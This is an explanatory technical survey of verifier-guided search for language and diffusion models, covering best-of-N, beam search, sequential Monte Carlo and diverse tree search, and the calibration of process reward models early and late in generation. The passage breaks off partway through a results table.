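# Exploration and exploitation in verifier-guided search: when to keep diverse candidates and when to commit

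## Guided generation and the choice between keeping and discarding candidates

Verifier-guided search improves the outputs of a generative model without retraining it. The model builds several outputs side by side, a second model scores them while they are incomplete, and the search continues some and drops the rest. Researchers use it with language models, mostly for mathematics and code, and with diffusion models, which generate images and other continuous data such as robot trajectories. It is a form of inference-time scaling (or test-time compute), which gives a fixed model more computation per question to get better answers.

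Early scores are unreliable because the opening lines of a proof, or the blurred first stages of an image, reveal little about the finished output. By the time scores become reliable, most of the output is in place and little can change. Discarding candidates early can therefore eliminate the only one that would have led to a correct answer, while never discarding any uses much of the available compute to finish outputs that had no chance.

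### Outputs built one step at a time

A language model writes a complete output in H steps, where H is the horizon. Each step adds a single token (a word or a piece of one) or a longer chunk, such as one line of a calculation. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible continuation of the text so far and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The base model is the model whose outputs the search steers, and a prefix is any partial output.

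*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a walk on a tree. The root is the prompt, each node is a prefix, each branch adds one step, and the leaves are complete outputs. Ordinary generation walks from the root to a leaf once. With ten plausible continuations per step and twenty steps, the tree has 10²⁰ leaves, too many to inspect, so a search covers only the few paths it generates.

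A diffusion model works by removing noise. During training, a forward process mixes random noise into a clean image x₀ over T small steps until almost nothing else remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. Generation then starts from pure noise and runs backward, from x_T through x_{T−1} down to x₀. With a stochastic sampler each step also adds a little fresh noise, so two runs from the same half-denoised state end in different images. As Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, the starting noise and the later noise draws together fix the result completely. That gives the same tree, except that each node has a continuum of branches. (A deterministic sampler makes no later draws, so all its branching happens at the root.)

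A half-denoised image plays the same role in the search as the first lines of a proof, so "prefix" can refer to both, even though the image already has all its pixels. Reward models trained on sharp images are less reliable on noisy ones, so in practice the search scores a prediction of the clean image, computed from the noisy one with a standard formula.

### Verifiers, values and the target distribution

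The reward r(y) of a complete output y is a non-negative number. For math problems, it is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier is a learned model that scores outputs. An outcome reward model scores only finished outputs, while a process reward model (PRM) also scores prefixes.

What a prefix's score ought to mean is less obvious. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, treat it as an estimate of the prefix's value:

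V*(prefix) = expected final reward if the base model completes the prefix.

With 0-or-1 rewards, the value of a prefix is the probability that a random completion of it is correct, so it depends on both the prefix and the base model. A flawless first half of a proof has a low value if the base model can seldom finish it, and a prefix with a mistake can have a decent value if the model often corrects its own mistakes.

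A toy example from Rohatgi and colleagues illustrates the definition. The base model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if the string has no c. A prefix of h letters without a c has value (2/3)^(H−h), and a prefix with a c has value 0. For three-letter strings, the empty prefix has value 8/27, or about 0.30. The value rises to 4/9 after "a" and to 2/3 after "ab", but once a "c" appears it falls to 0 and stays there.

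The value also leads to the usual statement of what guided generation should produce. The target distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each output by its reward and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · r(y) / Z,

where π_ref is the base model's distribution and Z is its average reward. In the toy case 8 of the 27 strings earn a reward, so each of those gets probability 1/8 and the others get none. When rewards are graded, many methods put exp(λr) in place of r. The factor λ is an inverse temperature: at zero it gives back the base model, and at high settings nearly all the probability goes to the best outputs.

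If the exact values were available, there would be no trade-off, because a single candidate could move down the tree by choosing each step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the resulting prefix. In the toy case it would start with a or b with equal probability, never write a c, and end as an exact sample from the target distribution. But exact values are typically intractable to compute, as Rohatgi and colleagues note. A common substitute is to generate many completions from many prefixes, record the rewards, and train a model to predict them. Where no trained PRM exists, people ask a language model to act as judge or use its log-probabilities. Each of these methods gives only an estimate, and the reason to keep more than one candidate is that the estimates contain errors.

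### Best-of-N, beam search and sequential Monte Carlo

The simplest method, best-of-N, never prunes. It draws N complete outputs independently from the base model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. If each output is correct with probability p and the final check is exact, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, that is 65% with ten outputs and over 99% with fifty.

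Drawing more candidates can lower accuracy when a learned verifier chooses among them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an off-the-shelf reward model. Accuracy rose with N at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. A larger sample includes more extreme scores, and the outputs that receive them are often ones the verifier overrates. This is usually called reward hacking. Huang and colleagues prove that it affects best-of-N once N passes a critical threshold. They also prove that, for any method that works by sampling and scoring, the worst-case shortfall in reward is at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), where ε² is the verifier's mean squared error and C grows as good outputs become rarer under the base model.

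Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. The method uses only the ranking of the scores (multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the output), so they measure a verifier by how often it misorders two typical outputs. They measure success by win-rate, the chance that the returned output beats an ordinary one. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. It is still open to reward hacking when N is large, so both analyses leave N to be tuned. Although best-of-N never prunes candidates, the choice of N determines how heavily it relies on the verifier.

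Beam search extends several prefixes, keeps only the highest-scoring few after each step, and splits the budget among them. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), or particle filtering, extends a population of candidates, weights them by score, and randomly draws the next population in proportion to those weights, so strong candidates tend to multiply and weak ones tend to vanish. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) contrast beam search, which treats the scores as exact, with random resampling, which leaves a lower-scoring candidate some chance of survival. This kind of pruning can improve accuracy. On most problems in the MATH500 benchmark, Golowich and colleagues found SMC more accurate than best-of-N when each used 32 candidates.

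### Why this is not a standard bandit problem

Exploitation here means generating the next completions from the prefixes that currently score highest. Exploration means generating some of them from lower-scoring prefixes, or from scratch, in case the scores are wrong. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) classes repeated independent sampling as pure exploration, because no output affects the next. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) explicitly divides the budget between finding good intermediate states and resampling from the best of them.

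The vocabulary comes from the multi-armed bandit, the textbook model of this dilemma. A player faces K arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and in every round pulls one arm and observes its reward. The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret, the total reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) observe that cumulative regret suits a medical trial, where each patient given the worse treatment suffers. A cosmetics firm that tests several creams and then sells one should instead care about simple regret, the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the one it finally picks.

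Search should be judged by the candidate it finally selects, because a failed completion uses only computation, and no more than a good one. In bandit terms, the goal is low simple regret, the gap between the final choice and the best arm, rather than low cumulative regret, the total loss over all pulls. Bubeck and colleagues prove that these goals conflict, since the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. To reduce simple regret as fast as possible, an algorithm must pull every arm a number of times proportional to the total number of pulls, but low cumulative regret allows only a logarithmic number of pulls on the inferior arms. A search that uses a standard bandit rule will therefore explore too little if its budget is large, though the standard rules can still perform better with small and moderate budgets.

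Search also returns an output rather than an arm, so only the best result counts. *Extreme bandits* (2026) formalizes this by judging the player on the largest reward found. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by defining the value of a prefix under a budget of N as the expected maximum reward over N completions. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 1 a tenth of the time and to 0.3 otherwise. For a single completion, the first prefix is better, with a reward of 0.6 against an average of 0.37. For twenty completions, the second is better, with an expected maximum of about 0.91. This reversal cannot occur when rewards are 0 or 1, because the expected maximum is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a completion earns 1, and this rises with p for any N.

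Even this version leaves out much of what makes search difficult. A standard bandit has a fixed set of arms, but candidates in a tree branch, and Misaki and colleagues point out that each call to a language model can return a new continuation of the same text. The number of arms therefore has no limit, and the search needs a rule for when to create another.

Repeatedly pulling a bandit arm brings the average reward closer to its true mean, but rerunning a deterministic verifier on the same prefix returns the same score with the same error. The score becomes more accurate mainly as the prefix grows, and extending the prefix uses computation and rules out alternatives. Su and colleagues describe this dilemma in diffusion models, where noisy early states are hard to evaluate but easy to redirect, and late states are the reverse. For language models, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) report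 in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that PRMs tend to be overconfident about early steps. Li and colleagues get a better estimate by generating several completions from each prefix and looking at their rewards, but those completions use part of the same compute budget.

A bandit algorithm can return to a neglected arm in a later round, but a search normally cannot return to a prefix it has dropped. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, identify this as a weakness of guided diffusion methods that only move from more noise to less, because the sampler cannot return to a promising state after a scoring error discards it. The most similar bandit algorithm is Successive Rejects, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. With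 K arms, it runs in K − 1 phases and permanently removes the arm with the lowest average reward after each one, yet its simple regret still falls exponentially with the number of pulls. However, it removes an arm based on repeated samples of the actual reward, whereas a search usually drops a prefix based on one indirect guess.

### An example with four prefixes

Suppose a search has four prefixes for a mathematics problem and enough compute for four completions. An exact check at the end can identify a correct answer, so the search succeeds if at least one completion is correct.

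| Prefix | True chance of a correct completion | Early score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 |

The verifier overrates B badly. A is the prefix worth finishing, and its score is middling. If prefix i has true chance pᵢ and receives nᵢ independent completions, the probability of success is

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ,

which is the formula that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *Every Rollout Counts* to compare ways of splitting a budget.

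Sampling all four completions from B, the top-scoring prefix, gives a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590 that at least one succeeds. Sampling one completion from each of the four prefixes raises that probability to 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.744.

The scores add up to 2.0, so proportional copying gives the prefixes shares of 0.25, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10, or 1, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.4 expected copies out of four completions. Systematic resampling, one of the schemes that Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016) analyze in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, turns these into whole numbers. It lays the expected copies end to end on a line of length 4, so that A covers 0 to 1, B covers 1 to 2.8, C covers 2.8 to 3.6 and D covers 3.6 to 4. It then draws one random offset u between 0 and 1 and puts marks at u, 1 + u, 2 + u and 3 + u. Each prefix gets one completion per mark in its stretch, which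 on average equals its expected number of copies.

| Offset u | Completions for A, B, C, D | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8³ = 0.795 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.744 |
| above 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.744 |

The average over the offset is 0.6 × 0.795 + 0.4 × 0.744, or about 0.775.

Now suppose the scores equal the true chances. At least one of four completions from A, the top scorer, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974. One completion from each candidate still gives 0.744, since that rule ignores the scores. The expected copies become 2.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. When the offset is below 0.4, A gets three completions and either B or C gets one, for a success rate of 1 − 0.4³ × 0.8 = 0.949. Otherwise, A gets two and B and C get one each, for a success rate of 1 − 0.4² × 0.8² = 0.898. Averaged over the offset,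 the success rate is about 0.918.

| Rule | Misleading scores | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| All four on the top scorer | 0.590 | 0.974 |
| One on each prefix | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Copies in proportion to score | 0.775 | 0.918 |

Full commitment is the worst method when the scores are misleading and the best when they are exact, with nothing else changed. Proportional copying never does terribly, but it beats an even split by only three points with misleading scores and trails full commitment by more than five points with exact scores.

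A compromise that gives two completions to each of the two top scorers reaches 0.898 in both columns, but this depends on A ranking second. If A's misleading score were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the top two would be B and C, and the figure would fall back to 0.590. For a rule with a hard cutoff, the size of a scoring error matters less than whether it pushes a good prefix below the cutoff.

Wang and colleagues generalize this point. They model each prefix's true chance of success as uncertain, using a Beta distribution centered on the normalized score wᵢ, with a parameter κ that sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around that score. As κ grows without limit, the best plan spends the whole budget on the top-scoring prefix. As κ approaches zero, each prefix either always succeeds or always fails, but which is unknown. A second completion of the same prefix then doesn't improve the odds,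 so the best plan is one completion for each of the highest-scoring prefixes. For values of κ in between, with k prefixes and N completions, the best allocation to prefix i is roughly (N + kκ)·wᵢ − κ, which gives the weakest prefixes less than a proportional share. With the misleading scores above and κ = 1, this rule assigns 1 completion to A, 2.6 to B, 0.6 to C and none to D.

The derivation assumes that the prefixes succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when several of them follow the same line of reasoning. It also needs a value for κ, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 could be accurate or badly wrong, and the only way to tell is to finish many prefixes and compare the results with the verifier's predictions.

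## How reliable scores are early and late in generation

The scores in the four-prefix example were invented, and the best rule depended on how wrong they were. Real verifiers can rank prefixes badly, be poorly calibrated, or both. A verifier ranks well if it gives higher scores to better prefixes for the same problem. It is calibrated if, for example, prefixes it scores at 0.8 lead to a correct answer about 80% of the time. A score's usefulness also depends on how much of the output is still open, because even a perfect score can't help once nothing can change.

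### Ranking and calibration

Beam search, like best-of-N, uses only the order of the scores. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that any increasing transformation of the true chance of success gives a perfect ranking, however badly calibrated it is. Resampling in proportion to the scores also depends on their size. Suppose two prefixes have true chances of 0.1 and 0.4, and a verifier scores them 0.8 and 0.9. Beam search still keeps the better one. Proportional resampling gives the better prefix 53% of the copies, when exact scores would give it 80%, so overconfidence here makes the search commit too little. Many SMC methods use exp(score) as the weight instead. Adding the same amount to every score then doesn't change how the copies are divided, so overestimates do harm only when they are uneven.

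A verifier can also be calibrated but useless for search. If it scored every prefix of a problem with that problem's average success rate, its scores would match the success frequencies but would not help choose between prefixes.

Park and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast in real PRMs. On MATH500, a single random answer from R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was correct 75.6% of the time. Using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose the best of 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.4%, even though that PRM's scores were poorly calibrated. Using ReasonEval-7B, which was better calibrated from the start, gave 62.8%, worse than picking an answer at random.

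### What the verifier scores in a diffusion model

The estimate of the clean image that the verifier scores usually comes from Tweedie's formula:

x₀|ₜ = (xₜ + (1 − ᾱₜ) · s(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ.

Here xₜ is the noisy image and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise grows. The term s(xₜ, t) comes from the diffusion network and points toward more probable images. It is called the "score function" but is unrelated to a verifier's score. The correction removes the expected noise, and dividing by √ᾱₜ restores the original brightness scale.

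The result approximates the average of all clean images that could have produced xₜ. Early in generation, those images differ widely, so their average is blurry. If half of them show a cup on the left of the table and half on the right, the estimate shows two faint cups. The value of the noisy image is the average reward of the possible clean images, but the verifier scores the average of those images. Images with the cup on either side might earn the full reward while the blurry average earns none. So even a reward model that scored every image correctly, including blurry ones, could misjudge an early state.

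Su and colleagues tested how well scores during generation predict the final ranking of images. For each of 100 prompts from DrawBench, a collection of difficult image descriptions, they started 16 images from different noise. At each stage they ranked the 16 by the reward of their estimates and computed the Spearman rank correlation with the final ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was weak in the early steps. Tasks such as filling in a missing region did not have this problem, because the verifier for those tasks measures the distance to known pixels.

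The correlation also varies with the type of prompt. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt describes, the correlation stayed low throughout generation for prompts about position, such as one object to the left of another. Image models guided by such rewards also succeed on fewer than 20% of those prompts on average.

These correlations compare a reward model's scores during generation with its own final score, which may itself be wrong. Su and colleagues used a reward model called ImageReward to guide six search methods on four versions of Stable Diffusion, and compared each with best-of-N at equal compute. The search methods beat best-of-N in 15 of the 24 comparisons when scored by ImageReward, but in only one when scored by HPSv2, a second model of human preferences. So even late in generation, a score that reliably predicts the final score may predict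 quality somewhat less reliably.

### Resampling once, at different times

Su and colleagues tested when a score is worth acting on by running a search that resamples only once and varying the step at which it does so. Resampling early either barely changed final quality or reduced it. Resampling in the middle steps helped most, and resampling later helped less because the structure of each image had already settled.

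It is tempting to read the weak early results as proof that early scores are bad, but some of this pattern would appear even with perfect scores. Suppose that by the chosen step a share s of the variance in final reward has already been settled, and that later noise decides the rest. The search copies its top-scoring candidate N times, finishes all the copies and returns the best. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the settled part of the reward. If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected improvement over a single random output, divided by the improvement from best-of-N, is

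ρ√s + √(1 − s).

The first term is the gain from choosing a good candidate to copy, and the second is the gain from choosing among its different endings.

| Share already settled | Accurate score (ρ = 1) | Weak score (ρ = 0.5) | Useless score (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

Even with an accurate score, the middle is the best time to resample, because the candidates already differ and can still change. But an accurate score would never make early resampling worse than best-of-N, so the early losses in the experiment suggest that the scores were poor. The model overestimates the damage, since real resampling usually keeps more than one candidate. At the last step, resampling can only duplicate finished images, so it cannot improve the best one.

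Samples can settle abruptly. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a diffusion model that generates points on the blue squares of a checkerboard, where some squares earn more reward than others. At first each point could end up on any of several squares, but once it settles on one, it is hard to move to another. Work on image models describes similar transitions, in which a picture's main content becomes fixed over a short part of the process. A search has to choose between squares before the points settle, when the verifier may have little information to score them with. One response is to change the number of candidates or the inverse temperature during generation.

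### Overconfident scores in language models

For language models, researchers can check a score against the prefix's value by counting how many of its completions are correct.

Giannone and colleagues compared PRM scores with the measured chance of success for 1,000-token prefixes on 128 MATH500 problems. Both PRMs they tested gave scores that were consistently too high, and the weaker PRM was more overconfident. Since all the prefixes had the same length, the comparison doesn't show whether the overconfidence fades later in the solution.

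Park and colleagues ran a broader study with six base models. They generated eight solutions per problem, cut each solution at its intermediate steps, and completed every prefix eight times. Their main metric is the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the prefixes into bins by score, took the gap in each bin between the average score and the average success rate, and averaged these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of prefixes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with four of the base models, on MATH500 and on 60 much harder problems from the AIME competition.

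| Base model | Calibration error, MATH500 | Calibration error, AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 |

An error of 0.508 means the scores were off by about 51 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this was overestimation, which made up 97% of the squared error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. A success rate estimated from eight completions has a standard error of up to 0.18, but that noise goes in both directions, so it can't explain consistent overestimation.

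Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker base models and harder problems. The table supports the claim about weaker models only on MATH500. On AIME the order reverses, and the 1B Llama model, which solves almost nothing there, has the smallest error of the four models. This may be because its mistakes are easy to spot, while a stronger model's wrong solutions look right.

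When a score determines how many completions to sample, overconfidence leads to too few samples. If each completion succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) completions. For C = 0.99, a score of 0.9 gives two completions, but if the true chance is 0.3, 13 are needed. Park and colleagues applied this rule to Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, with a maximum of 64 samples. The raw scores were so high that the rule gave about one sample per problem, and accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for the full 64. After they retrained the PRM to predict measured success rates, the rule used 64% of the full budget and accuracy reached 46.2%. They still used the original PRM to choose the final answer because it was already good at ranking.

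### Why process reward models err

Part of the overconfidence comes from a disagreement about what the score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers define a PRM as an estimate of the chance of eventual success, and others as a judgment of whether the current step is correct. These two quantities can differ widely early in a solution. If the base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability 0.9 and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, after two correct steps and 0.9², or 0.81, after eight. A perfect judge of steps would give a score of 1 both times. Read as a probability of success, that score is 57 percentage points too high after two steps and 19 points too high after eight.

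Labels taken from completions have the opposite weakness. They can be wrong about whether a step is correct, because a model sometimes recovers after a wrong step and often fails after a right one. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) found that these labels barely separated correct steps from incorrect ones. A PRM trained on them averaged only 27.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can locate the first mistake in a solution. ProcessBench doesn't measure how well a PRM estimates a prefix's value, which a search may need instead.

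The completions used to label a PRM's training data also often come from a different model than the one in use. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Frontier* that a PRM may give a prefix a high score because the stronger model that produced the labels could finish it, even if the model in use rarely can. The PRM's input does not identify the model that will complete the prefix, so the score is the same for a 1B model as for a 70B model.

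Tran and colleagues also point out that PRMs such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learn from binary labels, which discard most of the information about value. Suppose a prefix is labeled good when at least one of 16 completions succeeds. A prefix with a value of 0.1 is then labeled good 81% of the time, and one with a value of 0.9 almost always, so the PRM learns to give both a high score.

Keeping the actual success rate is better, but an estimate from 16 completions is still noisy. A prefix with a true value of 0.5 will get a label that is off by at least 0.125 about 45% of the time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore train a PRM to predict a Beta distribution over the value instead of a single number. Its mean μ serves as the ordinary score, and its concentration κ expresses how far to trust that score. Wang and colleagues' budget rule needed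 this second quantity, which the scores alone could not provide. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). With μ = 0.8, this is 0.2 when κ = 3 and 0.05 when κ = 63.

The PRM learns κ separately for each prefix, from the spread of completion results. On four benchmarks of mathematics problems with images, using both the score and κ to choose among 16 answers beat using a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model the PRM was built on. A learned κ can still be wrong on unfamiliar problems, for the same reasons the score can.

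Search also adds bias by favoring overrated prefixes, just as best-of-N favors overrated outputs. If 16 prefixes are equally good and the verifier's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score will exceed the true value by 0.18 on average. Park and colleagues took their prefixes from ordinary generation, without selection, so the prefixes that survive a real search may be even more overrated than their figures suggest. Tran and colleagues stress that discarding the other prefixes then makes the mistake permanent.

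### Whether late scores are more accurate in language models

Several studies report that partial scores become more informative as text grows, but they measure how well partial scores agree with final scores, not how accurate the scores are. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) tested 100 prompts and found a positive correlation between partial and final rewards for answers to the same prompt. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested 50 prompts and found that the correlation rose steadily as more of the answer was available. In both studies, the same reward model produced the partial and final rewards.

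In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared a PRM's score partway through a reasoning step with its score at the end of that step. The correlation was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. They explain this by treating the score as a sum of independent contributions from each token, which gives a correlation of √(τ/L) between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, and would apply equally to an unrelated quantity such as the number of commas in the step.

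In their experiments, dropping candidates in the middle of a step cut compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 on mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. A search can therefore often act a few dozen tokens sooner, using a score about as good as the one at the end of the step. These results are little evidence of whether scores are more reliable at the tenth step than at the first.

To find out whether scores become more accurate later in a solution, someone would have to compare them with measured success at several points. Giannone and colleagues used a single prefix length, and Park and colleagues report errors pooled over all positions. Both groups therefore assume that late scores are more accurate for language models, but do not demonstrate it.

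It is reasonable to assume that scores are more reliable late in generation, because less can still go wrong and the prefix may already contain the answer. The absence of mistakes so far also becomes a better predictor of success. But ReasonEval-7B did worse than random selection when choosing among complete solutions, so scoring the complete text does not guarantee a good ranking.

Ranking might improve toward the end of a solution while calibration gets worse. The true chance of success approaches 0 or 1 as a solution nears its end, so the average error of the scores could grow. For example, a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 for an early prefix with a 0.4 chance of success, but by 0.7 for a late prefix that can no longer succeed. A single accuracy figure for each position would hide the difference between ranking and calibration. Park and colleagues have released their prefixes with estimated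 success rates, so anyone with a PRM could measure ranking and calibration separately.

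## Beam search: keeping only the highest-scoring candidates

Unless beam search retains a pool of old prefixes, its only protection against deleting a good prefix by mistake is to keep several prefixes at once. How well this works depends on how many it keeps and how much they differ.

### The algorithm

Beam search has two parameters. The beam width b is the number of prefixes it keeps after each step, and the expansion number m is the number of continuations it samples from each prefix.

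1. Sample b·m first steps from the base model.
2. Score all b·m candidates with the verifier, keep the b with the highest scores and delete the rest.
3. Sample m next steps from each kept prefix, which brings the total back to b·m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every kept output is finished or reaches a length limit.
5. Return the finished output with the highest score, or the answer that most of them share.

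Each round generates b·m steps and calls the verifier once for each. Suppose there are 64 candidates per round. With b = 64 and m = 1, the search keeps every candidate, so it is the same as best-of-64. With b = 1 and m = 64, it follows a single path and picks the top-scoring of 64 continuations each round. Moving from the first setting to the second makes the search rely more on the verifier, while the amount of computation stays about the same.

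If the verifier's scores were exact values and rewards were 0 or 1, a beam width of 1 would be enough, provided that the search considered every continuation. The value of a prefix is the average of its continuations' values, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so at least one continuation has a value at least as high as the prefix's. Always taking the best continuation therefore keeps the value above zero, and a finished output with a value above zero is correct.

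This argument fails for graded rewards, because a prefix that only rarely leads to the best output can have a low average value, and the search then discards it and keeps many mediocre prefixes instead. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search uses exact values of exponentiated rewards and still rejects the first step of the best output at any width up to 2^(H/2−1), where H is the number of steps. For 40 steps, that width is 524,288.

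### How siblings fill the beam

Step 2 ranks all the candidates together and sets no limit on how many can come from one parent. Suppose b = 4 and m = 4, one kept prefix scores 0.9, and the other three score 0.7. If a new step changes a score by at most 0.05, all four children of the 0.9 prefix outrank the other twelve candidates. The beam still holds four prefixes, but they now share everything except their last step, so the search has in effect committed to one prefix because of one score.

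Survivors come to share an ancestor even when the scores contain no information, though more slowly. With 16 candidates and random selection, 3 of the other 15 candidates share a given survivor's parent, so any two survivors are siblings with probability 3/15, or 0.2. The chance that two survivors still descend from different prefixes ten steps back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real scores speed this up, because a child repeats its parent's text and tends to get a similar score.

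Siblings also tend to continue similarly. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran beam search on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 20 prefixes and sampling 20 children from each. They sampled several continuations from each prefix, converted the texts to vectors and measured their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Most pairs scored above 0.95. Prefixes with more similar continuations also led to fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation near −0.5. This correlation is better evidence than the high similarity scores alone, since any two solutions to one problem use the same numbers and much of the same wording.

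The same team then built a rule to save tokens when the four children sampled from a prefix were unusually similar. The rule kept only the two highest-scoring children and sampled two children from each, instead of the usual four. On MATH-500 with a PRM, this cut Qwen3-32B's token use from 10,070 to 7,780 per problem, and accuracy went from 86.3% to 86.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B, token use fell from 8,130 to 7,340 per problem, and accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.0%.

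Redundancy among candidates probably grows with the budget. Wang and colleagues compared REBASE, which divides completions among prefixes according to their scores, with their own method, DORA, which divides them among distinct lines of reasoning. DORA was more accurate on all three mathematics benchmarks, and its lead widened as the number of completions rose. The researchers suspect that larger samples contain more near-copies of the same line of reasoning, so that REBASE gives each copy its own share of completions.

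### Independent subtrees

Beeching, Tunstall and Rush encountered the same problem when they tested beam search with Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500 for Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024). Beam search with 4 candidates per step matched best-of-N with 16 solutions, and with 16 candidates per step it matched best-of-N with 256. But on the easier problems it often did worse than best-of-N, especially at large budgets. They inspected the search trees and found that a whole tree could end up descending from a single high-scoring step.

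Their remedy, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), changes only which candidates are compared with each other. With 16 candidates and m = 4, ordinary beam search keeps the best four candidates wherever they come from. DVTS divides the 16 first steps into four groups, keeps the best one in each group, and samples four continuations from it. Each group then continues as a separate subtree with a beam width of 1. The final candidates therefore come from four different first steps, and the search uses the same amount of compute as beam search.

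Beam search remained better at small budgets, and DVTS did better at large ones, mostly through gains on easy and medium problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points to a similar result elsewhere, in which adding parallel subtrees helped more than widening the beam at the same budget. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had earlier shown that with PaLM 2, a model now several generations old, beam search led at low budgets on MATH, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew.

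DVTS is only a partial remedy because each subtree is a greedy search that one bad choice can ruin. It also can't move compute from a hopeless subtree to a promising one. All the subtrees use the same verifier, so if it overrates a common mistake, several are likely to choose that mistake. Four subtrees that each succeed with probability 0.4 would therefore probably solve fewer than the 87% of problems (1 − 0.6⁴) they would solve if they were independent. Separate subtrees also don't make siblings less alike. When Huang, Lyu and colleagues added their rule to DVTS on MATH-500, tokens per problem fell from 12,100 to 4,900. Accuracy went from 60.7% to 59.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

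### When repeated sampling overtakes beam search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling at increasing scales. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write solutions, and used two kinds of verifier: a value model trained to predict whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer, and a PRM trained to judge each step. They raised the beam width from 1 to 32 while always sampling eight continuations from each prefix.

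Their measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, search with the PRM began more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each produced one solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the value model lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points.

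| MATH difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
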